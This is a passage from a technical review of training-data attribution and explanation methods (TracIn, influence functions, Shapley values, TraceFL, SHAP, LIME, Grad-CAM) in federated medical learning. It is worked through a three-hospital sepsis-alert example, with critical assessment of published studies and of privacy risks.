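Here $w_i$ holds the weights at checkpoint $i$, $\eta_i$ is the size of the training steps at that stage, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means training on record $z$ improved the prediction for patient $z'$. Garima and colleagues call such records proponents, and those with negative scores opponents.

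Garima and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. They changed 10% of the labels to wrong ones, then ranked the photographs by how strongly each influenced its own loss, since a mislabelled photograph is usually the only one that supports its label. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third method. To save computing, they applied TracIn and influence functions only to the last layer of the network.

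Influence functions and TracIn can disagree because they measure different things. If a dataset contains two copies of the same record, deleting one hardly changes the model, so an influence function gives both copies a low score. TracIn scores each copy by the effect of the training steps that used it.

The Hessian can also change a record's score from positive to negative. When Koh and Liang left it out of the scores for a model that distinguished ones from sevens, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many images with the same label scored as harmful. Lactate and respiratory rate are also always positive. If the patient at Hospital C does have sepsis, TracIn would therefore make every past patient with sepsis a proponent and every patient without it an opponent,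 unless the developers first subtract the average from each measurement.

Both formulas use the patient's loss, which depends on whether she has sepsis, and nobody knows this when the alert goes off. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) avoids this problem by measuring a record's effect on the model's confidence in its own prediction. A positive score then means that deleting the record would make the model less confident.

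### What a federation withholds, and from whom

In ordinary machine learning, the developer has everything these formulas need. In a federation, the ingredients are in different places:

| Ingredient | Influence functions | TracIn | Who has it in the sepsis federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the patient in question | Needed | Needed at each checkpoint | Hospital C |
| Final model | Needed | Useful as the last checkpoint | Everyone |
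| Earlier models and step sizes | Not needed | Needed | Any hospital or server that saved them |
| Gradient for each training record | Needed | Needed at each checkpoint | Only the hospital with the record |
| Hessian averaged over all records | Needed | Not needed | Nobody, but each hospital can compute its part |

Hospital C could run TracIn on its own 1,000 patients without asking anyone, but the developers have no records to run it on. Nobody could run either method on all 10,000 patients in the usual way.

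But the hospitals could do it together. TracIn never compares one training record with another, so Hospital C could send its patient's gradients to A and B, and each hospital could score its own records. Influence functions are harder because they use the Hessian, but Koh and Liang never write it out in full. They only multiply it repeatedly by a list of numbers. The overall Hessian is an average of the hospitals' Hessians, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so each hospital can do the multiplication on its own records and send the result to be averaged with those weights, as in federated averaging.

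Koh and Liang, like Garima and colleagues, worked with data in one place, so how well this would work between real hospitals is an open question. Most research on explaining federated models has taken a different approach. *Explainable AI Approaches in Federated Learning* (Tunduny and Shibwabo, 2026) reviewed 26 studies, seven of them on health. The techniques it describes, such as heat maps over images and scores for each input, explain a prediction using the patient's data or a simpler copy of the model, not training records.

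### Do privacy and attribution conflict?

Storing records locally doesn't by itself rule out attribution if hospitals can compute it without moving any records. Federated learning also doesn't guarantee that outputs reveal nothing about the training data, since Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe attacks that recover information about patients from federated models. Attribution doesn't require such an attack, because a hospital that runs TracIn already has its records and calculates how they affected the model, rather than trying to guess the records from the model.

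Secure aggregation hides each hospital's updates from the server. This prevents the server from doing most kinds of hospital-level attribution, but each hospital can still score its own patients. The joint Hessian calculation needs only sums, so secure aggregation could be used to protect it.

Hatherley and colleagues are nearly right about one protection, differential privacy. It limits how much any record can influence the model, so an accurate attribution method would have to give every patient a score close to zero, and the added noise could easily hide the differences between patients. This has little to do with federation, because a single hospital that trained with differential privacy would face the same problem.

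The limit is much weaker for groups, because ε grows to $k \times \varepsilon$ for $k$ records together. With ε at 0.1 for one patient and δ at zero, ten patients can multiply the probability of a result by up to $e$, or about 2.7. For Hospital A's 6,000 patients, the limit is too high to rule anything out. Noise that hides each individual patient's effect can therefore leave the effect of a whole hospital visible.

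### What the scores can leak

Attribution inside each hospital can reveal patient data even though the records stay where they are, starting with the data of the patient at Hospital C. In the sepsis model, a patient's gradient is her predicted risk minus her actual outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), multiplied by her measurements. If she has sepsis, Hospital C would send A and B the numbers −0.40, −1.20 and −11.2, for the starting value, lactate and respiratory rate. A and B could then divide the second and third numbers by the first to get her exact lactate (3.0) and respiratory rate (28).

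The returned scores can be just as revealing. Each TracIn score at a single checkpoint is a known multiple of the dot product between the gradient Hospital C sent and the gradient of one patient at Hospital A. If Hospital C sends three suitably different gradients and gets back three scores for the same man, it can solve for the three unknown numbers in his gradient, which are 0.92, 7.4 and 18.5. Dividing the second and third numbers by the first gives his lactate of 8.0 and respiratory rate of 20, and the first number's positive sign shows that Hospital A recorded no sepsis.

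Reconstructing a record this way would take far more queries for a network with a million weights. But someone could still invent a patient with a rare combination of findings and check whether a hospital returns an unusually high score. If it does, the hospital has probably treated someone similar. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the hospitals compute the scores afterwards from the original records.

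Hospitals could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries, adding noise or returning only one total for all their patients. A total is much safer, but it doesn't tell an investigator which record to check. It may be better for staff at Hospital A to check the highest-scoring records themselves and report only how many mistakes they found.

### Leaving one hospital out

Attributing an alert to hospitals requires less information than attributing it to individual patients. If hospitals take one training step per round, each hospital's update is its average gradient times the step size, with the sign reversed. A server that receives the updates separately can multiply them by the patient's gradient to get each hospital's total TracIn score without seeing any records. If hospitals take many steps per round, the result is approximate.

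A simpler method is to leave one hospital out of the average and see how the patient's risk changes. Without Hospital A, the lactate weight is 0.35, or (0.12 + 0.02) ÷ 0.4. The table gives the results for all three hospitals.

| Hospital left out | Lactate weight | Patient's score | Risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% | Yes |
| A | 0.35 | −0.05 | 49% | No |
| B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 63% | Yes |
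| C | 0.53 | 0.50 | 62% | Yes |

Only Hospital A's contribution changes whether there is an alert. Hospitals B and C slightly lower the patient's predicted risk because their lactate weights are lower than A's.

The 49% still reflects Hospital A's influence. Hospitals B and C arrived at 0.4 and 0.2 in the last round by starting from a global model that A had helped to shape in every earlier round. The calculation also keeps the starting value of −2.5 and the respiratory weight of 0.05, which A's patients influenced too. To find the patient's risk under a model that A had never helped to train, hospitals B and C would have to repeat the whole training, and the result might be well above or below 49%.

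Influence functions are a poor substitute for this retraining because they assume a small change, and removing 6,000 of 10,000 records is a large one. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out that the usual estimate can be inaccurate for groups of records. They propose a more detailed estimate that came closer to the true effects in linear models.

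The result also depends on how the federation divides its patients into hospitals. Suppose Hospital A were split into two sites with 3,000 patients each, both with a lactate weight of 0.6. Leaving out either site would lower the risk only to 57%, and the alert would stay. An investigator who tested one site at a time would conclude that no single site was decisive, even though the two together determine the alert.

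### Shapley values over hospitals

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this overlap by considering every possible combination of hospitals. Imagine the hospitals joining one at a time, and note how much the result changes when each joins. A hospital's Shapley value is its average change over all the possible orders:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

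Here $K$ is the number of hospitals, $S$ is any group without hospital $k$, and $v(S)$ is the result for that group. Applying the same method to a model's inputs is a common form of feature attribution.

In the sepsis example, let $v$ be the lactate weight, which is zero before any hospital joins. Three hospitals can join in six orders. Hospital A joins first in two of them and raises the weight from 0 to 0.60. It joins second in two others, adding 0.13 after B and 0.34 after C. In the last two, it joins third and adds 0.15. Its average contribution across the six orders is 0.33.

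| Hospital | Share × weight | Effect compared with leaving it out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | +0.15 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Hospital B's data raised the patient's predicted risk compared with a model that ignores lactate, which is where the Shapley calculation starts, but lowered it compared with a model trained only on data from Hospitals A and C. A report that Hospital B "contributed" to an alert therefore means little unless it states the comparison.

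Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Three hospitals form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, but the 16 hospitals in Taiwan's trial would form 65,536. Retraining a model for each group is impractical, so researchers use approximations. They also tend to measure each hospital's contribution to something other than one patient's alert, such as accuracy on a test set. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) describes research that uses such scores to encourage hospitals to take part and to divide rewards among them.

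A hospital can receive a high score without having improved the model. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant's score can rise substantially while the accuracy of the shared model stays the same. Other participants' scores also changed, although their data had not. Anyone who uses these scores to pay hospitals or assign blame would need other evidence.

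### Tools for finding a faulty hospital

Software developers have built tools to find the participant behind a problem. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) adapts the debugger, a program that lets developers pause other software and examine it. The server saves every participant's model from every round. If performance starts to fall in round 8, a developer can go back to that round, remove one participant and retrain from there. This estimates the effect of removing a hospital better than changing the last average does, although it keeps whatever the hospital contributed before round 8.

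To decide whom to remove, FedDebug feeds random images to all the participants' models and records which units in each network become active. It then flags the participant whose removal leaves the others most alike. In tests with 10, 30 or 50 participants, one of whom had only wrong labels, it found the faulty participant every time. With two to seven faulty participants, it was right 90.3% of the time on average, but only 50% to 80% of the time for one type of network with 50 participants. When 40% of the faulty participant's labels were wrong, its accuracy was about 58% for one type of network and 87.5% for another. The tests used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, not medical data.

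A hospital with unusual patients may also look faulty to a tool that searches for the odd one out. The same researchers tested FedDebug on medical images in *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), which introduced their second tool later that year. When participants' data differed most, FedDebug never found the faulty participant on abdominal CT scans or microscope images of the colon. Even when the data differed least, it was right only 44% of the time on the CT scans and 69% on the colon images.

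TraceFL starts from a single prediction. It runs the patient's data through the shared model and measures how strongly each unit in the network affects the output. It then splits the signal going into each unit between the participants. For participant $k$ and unit $j$, the contribution is

$$c_j \; p_k \sum_i w_k^i\, z^i$$

where $c_j$ is the unit's effect on the output, $p_k$ is the participant's share of the training data, $w_k^i$ are the participant's own weights for the unit, and $z^i$ are the signals that the weights multiply. TraceFL adds up these contributions over all units, giving more importance to later layers.

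For the lactate part of the sepsis score, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 3.0 = 1.08 for Hospital A, 0.36 for B and 0.06 for C. These add up to the 1.5 points that lactate contributes, so A accounts for 72%, B for 24% and C for 4%. But TraceFL then converts the contributions to a scale that exaggerates small ones, and the final figures are 54%, 26% and 20%. A reader who took these as shares of responsibility would think Hospital C had five times its actual effect.

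Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six datasets, including 107,180 colon images and 58,830 abdominal CT images. They divided the data among simulated participants. On average, TraceFL identified the responsible participant about 99% of the time. For correct predictions, however, they counted TraceFL's answer as right if the participant it named had training images with the predicted label. This criterion works when only one hospital has images of, say, mucus. In the sepsis federation, all three hospitals have patients with and without sepsis, so any answer would count as right.

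A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers gave one of ten participants wrong labels, for example by changing images of cancer-associated tissue to "adipose" (fat), and looked at the mistakes the shared model then made. TraceFL found the faulty participant every time on both medical datasets. Real hospitals' errors are likely to be rarer and less consistent, so TraceFL might do worse in practice.

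TraceFL also found the responsible participant nearly every time when the researchers trained a text classifier with noise added for differential privacy. This fits the earlier point that hospitals can remain visible when patients are hidden. However, Gill and colleagues report the noise settings but not ε, so it is hard to tell how much privacy the noise provided. Secure aggregation is a bigger problem for both tools, because they need access to each participant's model at the server.

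### Attribution under secure aggregation

Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) try to get around this problem in *FedAttr*. They consider a publisher that licenses documents to some institutions but not to others. The publisher hides a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the text and wants to know which participants in a federation trained a language model on that text. To estimate one participant's update, the server uses secure aggregation to get the summed updates of two random groups, one that includes the participant and one that doesn't. The difference between the sums is the participant's update plus noise from the other members, which cancels out on average over many pairs of groups.

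In the tests, FedAttr identified within five rounds every participant that had used the watermarked text, and it flagged no others. It added 6.3% to the training time. The researchers calculated an upper limit on how much the estimates reveal about each update, and this limit is lower when the groups are larger.

A federation of three hospitals is too small for this. The method requires the group without Hospital A to leave out at least one other hospital, so the group would consist of B or C alone. The server would then see that hospital's individual update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

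Zhang and colleagues also had to account for earlier rounds of training. Once some participants had trained on the watermarked text, the shared model carried the watermark, and the others started the next round from that model. A test of the individual updates then wrongly flagged more than 57% of the participants who had not trained on the text. FedAttr reduces these errors by comparing each estimate with the current shared model, so it measures only what the participant added in that round.

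*ProToken* (2026) attributes a language model's answers to participants in its training, and reports an average accuracy of 98.62% across 16 configurations and 92% to 95% at larger scale. A tool like this could be useful if hospitals train a shared model to write clinical notes, but it wouldn't show whether the notes were correct.

### Influence is not evidence of error

Hospital A's records determine whether the patient at Hospital C gets an alert, but they may still be accurate. If A tests lactate in everyone with a fever, its records may give the best estimate of how lactate relates to sepsis, and leaving them out would make the model worse. Removing them lowers the patient's estimated risk from 60% to 49%, but this doesn't show whether she has sepsis, and if she does, A's records are why the model alerted her clinicians.

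The same is true of single patients. Koh and Liang point out that records with a high loss have more influence, so unusual patients can dominate a model. The record of the man with a lactate of 8.0 and no sepsis might contain a coding mistake, or he might have had a seizure, and only someone who can read his chart can tell which.

Attribution is still a good way to decide which charts to read. With the unit mix-up described earlier, a Hospital A patient with a lactate of 3 would be recorded in the data as having 27. That record would probably have a large influence and appear near the top of A's list. A mistake that affected all of A's records equally would be harder to find this way, because no patient would stand out.

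Finding the mistakes could take considerable work. If 600 of Hospital A's 6,000 patients had the wrong diagnosis, and TracIn worked as well on their records as it did on the photographs, staff would have to read 1,200 charts to find about 480 of the mistakes.

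## Why one recommendation can get different explanations at different hospitals

Suppose the clinician at Hospital C doubts the sepsis alert and asks a specialist at Hospital A for a second opinion. Both enter the patient's lactate and respiratory rate into the same model and get the same risk, about 60%. Both then run the same explanation software. Neither makes a mistake, but the software lists lactate as the main reason for the alert at Hospital A and respiratory rate at Hospital C.

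The software calculates feature attributions, which measure how much each input moved the output compared with some other value that input might have had. It usually takes those other values from a set of reference patients, called the background data. Each hospital has used its own patients as background data, so the same recommendation can get different attributions at different hospitals.

### How SHAP divides up a score

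SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the same Shapley formula that divided the lactate weight among hospitals, but $S$ is now a group of the model's inputs. To find $v(S)$, the software sets the inputs in $S$ to the patient's own values, fills in the rest from the background patients, and averages the model's outputs. Adding an input to $S$ replaces its background values with the patient's value, which corresponds to a hospital joining the federation in the earlier calculation.

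At Hospital A, the background patients have an average lactate of 1.2 and an average respiratory rate of 18, so their average score is −2.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 = −1.0. Switching to the patient's lactate of 3.0 raises this by 0.9, and switching to her respiratory rate of 28 raises it by another 0.5, to her score of 0.4. The order makes no difference because the model only adds. For any model of this kind, the Shapley formula reduces to

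attribution = weight × (patient's value − background average)

At Hospital C, the average respiratory rate is also 18, but the average lactate is 2.6. This would happen if Hospital C tests lactate only in patients who already look very ill, as suggested earlier.

| | Compared with A's patients | Compared with C's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of background patients | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Lactate | 0.5 × (3.0 − 1.2) = **0.9** | 0.5 × (3.0 − 2.6) = 0.2 |
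| Respiratory rate | 0.05 × (28 − 18) = 0.5 | 0.05 × (28 − 18) = **0.5** |
| Patient's score | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both columns add up to her score, and both are correct. The first explains why her score is higher than the average at Hospital A, where a lactate of 3.0 is unusual. The second explains why it is higher than the average at Hospital C, where many patients have a lactate close to hers and her fast breathing stands out more. The contributions given earlier, 1.5 for lactate and 1.4 for respiratory rate, came from a third comparison, with an imaginary patient whose lactate and respiratory rate were both zero.

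The order does matter if the software explains the probability instead of the score. A patient with Hospital A's average values has a risk of 27%. Switching lactate first adds 20.6 percentage points and switching it second adds 22.1, so SHAP assigns lactate the average, about 21, and respiratory rate about 12. A patient with Hospital C's average values has a risk of 43%, to which lactate adds 5 points and respiratory rate adds 12. The leading reason is therefore still lactate at Hospital A and respiratory rate at Hospital C.

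As with hospitals, the number of possible groups grows quickly, so for large models the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of groups and background patients.

### Why a common background is hard to build

The hospitals could avoid the disagreement by comparing every patient with the same reference group. This is easy for the sepsis formula because the calculation uses only averages, which a federated query can return. If Hospital B's average lactate is 1.4, the average over all 10,000 patients is 0.72 + 0.42 + 0.26 = 1.4. Lactate then contributes 0.8 and respiratory rate 0.5, whichever hospital runs the software.

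To explain a neural network's recommendation, the software needs whole records from individual background patients, not just averages. The effect of lactate might depend on age, kidney function and medication, so the software has to run the network on mixtures of the patient's values and each background patient's values. The hospitals joined a federation to avoid sharing those records.

The hospitals could instead leave the background records in place and share the patient's record. Each hospital would calculate her SHAP scores against its own patients, and the hospitals would then average the scores, weighted by their patient numbers. For lactate this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as before. The two methods also give equal results for a network that uses SHAP as described here. Sharing her record would protect the background patients' privacy, but she would lose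 some of her own because Hospital C would have to send her measurements to two other hospitals every time someone wanted an explanation.

Hospitals could also agree on one fixed reference patient, such as one with a lactate of 1.0 and a respiratory rate of 16. Lactate would then contribute 1.0 and respiratory rate 0.6 at every hospital, and no hospital would have to share records. This works less well for a model with hundreds of inputs, because it is unclear what counts as normal for a list of medications or past diagnoses.

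The hospitals could also use synthetic patients. For medical measurements taken over time, Düsing and Cimiano (2026), in *Toward Improved Time-Series Explanations for Federated Learning in Healthcare*, combined each site's own background data with synthetic data. They generated the synthetic data with a generative adversarial network, partly to reduce the risk of leaking patient information. This method trains one network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. However, a generator trained on few patients with a rare disease may represent them badly.

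A common background would also not suit every purpose. Of the 10,000 pooled patients, 6,000 come from Hospital A, so a clinician at Hospital C who must decide which of several very ill patients to see first may learn more from a comparison with her own hospital's patients. A team that compares alerts between hospitals needs the common background. In either case, the explanation is hard to interpret unless the software shows which patients it used for the comparison.

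### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the complex model with a simple one that behaves similarly for patients close to a given patient. The software creates many slightly altered copies of her record and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few inputs, and gives more importance to the copies closest to her actual record. LIME presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

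LIME creates the copies at random, so it can give different explanations for the same patient on two runs, as Tunduny and Shibwabo point out in their review of explainable federated learning. The explanation also depends on how well the simple model fits.

For the sepsis score, LIME would find the true weights of 0.5 for lactate and 0.05 for respiratory rate. These can't be compared directly, since one millimole per litre is a large change in lactate and one breath per minute is a small change in breathing. LIME can put them on the same scale by multiplying each weight by how much that measurement typically varies between patients, so it can also depend on background data. Suppose respiratory rate has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6 at Hospitals A and C, while lactate has one of 0.5 at A and 1.5 at C. Respiratory rate then scores 0.3 at both, while lactate scores 0.25 at A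 and 0.75 at C. LIME would put respiratory rate first at A and lactate first at C, the reverse of SHAP, because SHAP measures how far the patient is from the background average, while LIME on this scale measures how much a typical change would matter.

For images, the most common method is Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record where they find each one. The last convolutional layer contains a set of small grids, one for each pattern. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y$ is the model's score for a diagnosis, Grad-CAM calculates

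$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heat}_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. The first formula finds how much the score would rise if the pattern became stronger. The second adds up the patterns present in each cell according to their effect and drops any negative totals. The software then stretches the grid over the original image as a heatmap.

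The heatmap is coarse. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 pixel image. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of models that recognise crop diseases, heatmaps from a grid this size usually covered a large part of the leaf instead of individual spots. A heatmap this coarse would have the same problem with a small nodule on a chest X-ray.

Grad-CAM uses no background patients, so two hospitals with the same model and image will get the same heatmap unless one has trained its copy further.

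### Why a score is not a medical reason

All three methods describe how the model's output depends on its inputs. In the sepsis example, lactate would contribute 0.9 whether an infection or a seizure had raised it. If a mix-up of units at Hospital A had distorted the weight, SHAP would multiply by the distorted weight and produce a score that looked normal. An attribution can therefore describe the model accurately and still be a poor reason to give antibiotics.

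The difference can be hard to spot, as a study of heart disease shows. Sathi, Jany and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Federated Learning for Multi-Class Heart Disease Diagnosis via ECG Fiducial Features*, trained a network to classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat), ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) or healthy. They report 92% accuracy, and their SHAP and LIME explanations highlight features that cardiologists use, such as the heights of the waves and the intervals between them.

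But the recordings for each diagnosis came from a different public database. The arrhythmia recordings came from 47 people, the ischaemia recordings from 79 and the healthy ones from 40. Equipment, electrode positions and the age of the participants can all affect wave heights, so the network could have learned partly to recognise the database. SHAP would list wave height as important whether or not the network had done so. Sathi and colleagues also removed premature and ectopic beats as noise. These beats are a kind of arrhythmia, so removing them makes it less clear what distinguished the arrhythmia group from the others.

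Heatmaps have the same limitation. Practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine inspect the tongue, and *Beyond transparency* (Zheng, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in that field, notes that a highlighted region might be a clinically meaningful sign or just an artefact of the photograph. *Augmented Decisions*, a review of AI for glaucoma, cites similar findings from Wong and colleagues' 2024 review of 24 eye studies, which listed low resolution, sensitivity to scale and spurious correlations among the weaknesses of heatmaps.

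### Does federated training change the explanations?

Federated training could affect explanations even if everyone used the same background, because averaging the hospitals' updates may produce a model that relies on different inputs than one trained on pooled records. Few studies have tested this. Tunduny and Shibwabo's review covered 26 studies up to 2024, of which eight used SHAP, five used LIME and five used Grad-CAM. Two of the LIME studies and three of the Grad-CAM studies were about health, but none of the SHAP studies were. Nineteen of the 26 applied existing techniques, mostly ones designed for central training.

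Almost all the evaluation measures in the review's table, such as accuracy and precision, assess whether the model's predictions are right. They would not reveal a problem with its heatmaps, which could point to random parts of the image even if the model were 95% accurate.

Researchers who do evaluate explanations can test them for faithfulness and agreement. A faithful explanation reflects what the model used, and researchers often test this by removing the highlighted inputs and checking whether the model's confidence falls. Agreement is how well the explanation matches what an expert would point to. If a model recognised pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a heatmap over the lungs would agree with radiologists better than one over the label, but only the heatmap over the label would be faithful.

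The best-known positive result comes from *FedIHRAS*, in which Serrano, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 874,000 chest X-rays in a simulated federation, with four public datasets standing in for four hospitals. They measured how well the model's Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped with areas that radiologists had marked. Their measure was intersection over union, the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers. The federated model scored 99.5% as high as a centrally trained model, and 97.9% as high on a second measure of whether the heatmap points to the right place.

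These percentages are ratios between two models, so they don't show how good either model's heatmaps were. The federated model's overlap could have been 0.398 against the central model's 0.40, or 0.796 against 0.80. The percentages also don't show that the two models agreed, because heatmaps that cover different parts of the marked area can get the same score. Eight radiologists rated the system's written reports, but not whether its heatmaps were faithful to the model. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It gives ε for differential privacy as both 0.8 and 0.5, and average AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, as both 0.911 and 0.878.

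*FedXCrop* compared heatmaps from a central and a federated model on six photographs, chosen before anyone had calculated an explanation. For several photographs, the two models' heatmaps emphasised different regions. On a grape leaf with black rot, for example, the central model's heatmap concentrated below the leaf's centre, while the federated model's spread over the middle. A second method, SmoothGrad, gave finer maps, but noisier ones for the federated model. The comparison was visual, so it did not test which heatmap was more faithful to its model.

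Similar heatmaps don't guarantee similar performance. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) compared a central model with a federated one that used differential privacy, on chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive findings that are right, was 0.857 for the central model and 0.716 for the federated one. When both models correctly identified a case, their SHAP heatmaps highlighted the same regions. An investigator would also want to see the cases the federated model missed, where the regions might have differed.

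The clearest test of faithfulness is in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (Shahid and Mehboob, 2026). Shahid and Mehboob trained networks to detect deepfakes, which are manipulated videos of people, using images of faces divided among five simulated participants. They varied how much the mix of real and fake images differed between participants, then removed the regions that Grad-CAM had highlighted and measured how much the model's confidence fell. When the participants' data differed slightly or moderately, the federated models' explanations were at least as faithful as the central model's, although Shahid and Mehboob had expected them to be less faithful at every level. When the data differed most, the heatmaps became incoherent and, on average, misleading about what had driven the output.

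This suggests that heterogeneous data harm explanations more than federation itself does. The evidence is thin because the study compared only four levels of inequality. It found a perfect rank correlation between inequality and loss of faithfulness, but with four values that would happen by chance one time in 24. The level at which the heatmaps broke down may also differ for X-rays. It would be worth running the test before hospitals with very different patients, such as a children's hospital and a cancer centre, rely on a shared model's heatmaps.

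Simple models seem to be less affected. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* used federated training to repeat eight published health studies, each with between 159 and 53,423 participants. The coefficients and odds ratios that researchers interpret in such studies were comparable to those from central training. In medical imaging, Penzel, Scheliga and colleagues (2026), in *Model utility and explainability in federated learning*, examined both a model's usefulness and its explanations in a case study of photographs of the back of the eye.

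### Making the hospitals' explanations agree

Hospitals often train their copy of a shared model a little more on their own patients, so their models may differ. In the sepsis example, suppose the lactate weight is 0.6 at Hospital A, 0.4 at B and 0.2 at C, and all three use Hospital A's patients as the background. For the patient with a lactate of 3.0, lactate contributes 1.08 at Hospital A, 0.72 at B and 0.36 at C. Respiratory rate contributes 0.5 at all three, so it is the leading reason at Hospital C, this time because of the model rather than the background.

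*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "explanation drift" for identical predictions that rely on different features at different sites. Its method, xFedAlign, is meant to reduce this drift during training.

1. Each participant trains a small surrogate model that imitates its copy of the main model.
2. The participant uses the surrogate to calculate how much each group of inputs contributes to each possible output, averaged over its own data. It keeps only the largest contributions and adds a little noise.
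3. The server takes the middle value of each contribution across participants and sends the resulting profile back to everyone.
4. Each participant adjusts its surrogate so that its explanations move towards the shared profile.

In the example, lactate makes up 68% of the total contribution at Hospital A, 59% at B and 42% at C, so the shared profile would put it at 59%. If Hospital C's surrogate moved far enough towards that profile, the clinician there would see lactate listed first, even though respiratory rate contributes more in her hospital's model. The surrogate still has to imitate the model, which limits how far it can move. But step 4 adjusts only the surrogate, so it can make the explanations more alike without making the models' reasoning more alike.

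Wasif and colleagues tested xFedAlign with eight simulated participants, mainly on handwritten digits, everyday photographs, news articles, film reviews and financial records. On digits divided very unequally among the participants, drift was 0.076, compared with 0.110 when each participant calculated its explanations separately. Zero drift would mean that every participant's average explanation matched the shared reference. The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing the inputs that the explanations ranked as most important. The model's average remaining confidence was 0.170 with xFedAlign and 0.337 with the separate explanations, so xFedAlign had identified more of what the model used. On news articles, however, the separate explanations did slightly better when the researchers added important inputs back instead of removing them. The study's main results do not compare the explanations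 with radiologists' judgements.

The drift scores somewhat favour xFedAlign because they measure each method against its own reference, and xFedAlign's reference is the profile it moved the surrogates towards. Turning off step 4 raised drift only from 0.084 to 0.093, so other parts of the method, such as the surrogates themselves, may account for much of the improvement.

The only medical dataset, brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, was also divided unequally. On it, xFedAlign had a drift of 0.0018, compared with 0.048 for separate explanations, and an accuracy of 0.779, compared with 0.464 for ordinary federated averaging. The gain in accuracy is surprising because Wasif and colleagues say that aligning the explanations does not constrain the main model's training. The two models may have differed in some other way, which may also explain part of the fall in drift.

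Some disagreement between hospitals is also worth keeping. If lactate really matters less at Hospital C because of which patients it tests, an explanation that hides this difference removes useful information. *MyThisYourThat for interpretable identification of systematic bias in federated learning* takes the opposite approach to xFedAlign. With four participants, it lets each one see on its own image how the features others have learned differ from its own. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning*, calculate how much each input contributes to the model's error across participants. When the model gets worse, developers can then see more than a single number for overall performance.

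### When another institution holds the variable

In vertical federation, institutions hold different variables about the same patients, so one institution's explanation may leave out variables that another holds. Eight of the 26 studies in Tunduny and Shibwabo's review used vertical federation, but only one of those eight was about health.

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example holds the lactate values and the hospital holds only the respiratory rates. The laboratory compares the patient with its reference patients and sends back a contribution of 0.9. The clinician can see that respiratory rate added 0.5 and "laboratory data" added 0.9, but not which test the 0.9 came from. If the laboratory's part of the model used several tests, the 0.9 could come from lactate alone, or from 1.6 for lactate and −0.7 for a reassuring kidney test. The clinician couldn't tell whether to repeat a test,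 or which one.

She also couldn't spot an obvious error. If someone had mixed up the units and recorded her patient's lactate as 27, a clinician who saw the lactate value would notice at once. She could see only the total, so she would know just that the laboratory's data had raised the risk a great deal.

The partner may have good reason to withhold the name. If a health insurer's data raised a patient's estimated risk and the explanation listed "HIV medication", the explanation would disclose a diagnosis that the patient might not have told this hospital about. A partner could give a broad category, such as "current medication", or release the name when the treating clinician requests it. The institutions have to agree on this in advance, because the software can't determine who is entitled to know.

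The institutions must cooperate even to calculate the contributions. For a network that mixes both institutions' data, SHAP needs the model's output for many combinations of patient values and background values, and each institution can supply only its own half of each combination. Both halves of the background values must also come from the same patients, or the software will combine one person's laboratory results with another person's breathing measurements.

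### What an explanation can reveal about patients

Tunduny and Shibwabo warn that explanations might inadvertently reveal attributes of participants' data, though they give no example. With the sepsis formula, anyone who knows the lactate weight, the patient's lactate and her lactate attribution at Hospital A can calculate the average lactate of A's background patients. Dividing the attribution by the weight gives 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and subtracting that from her lactate gives an average of 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2.

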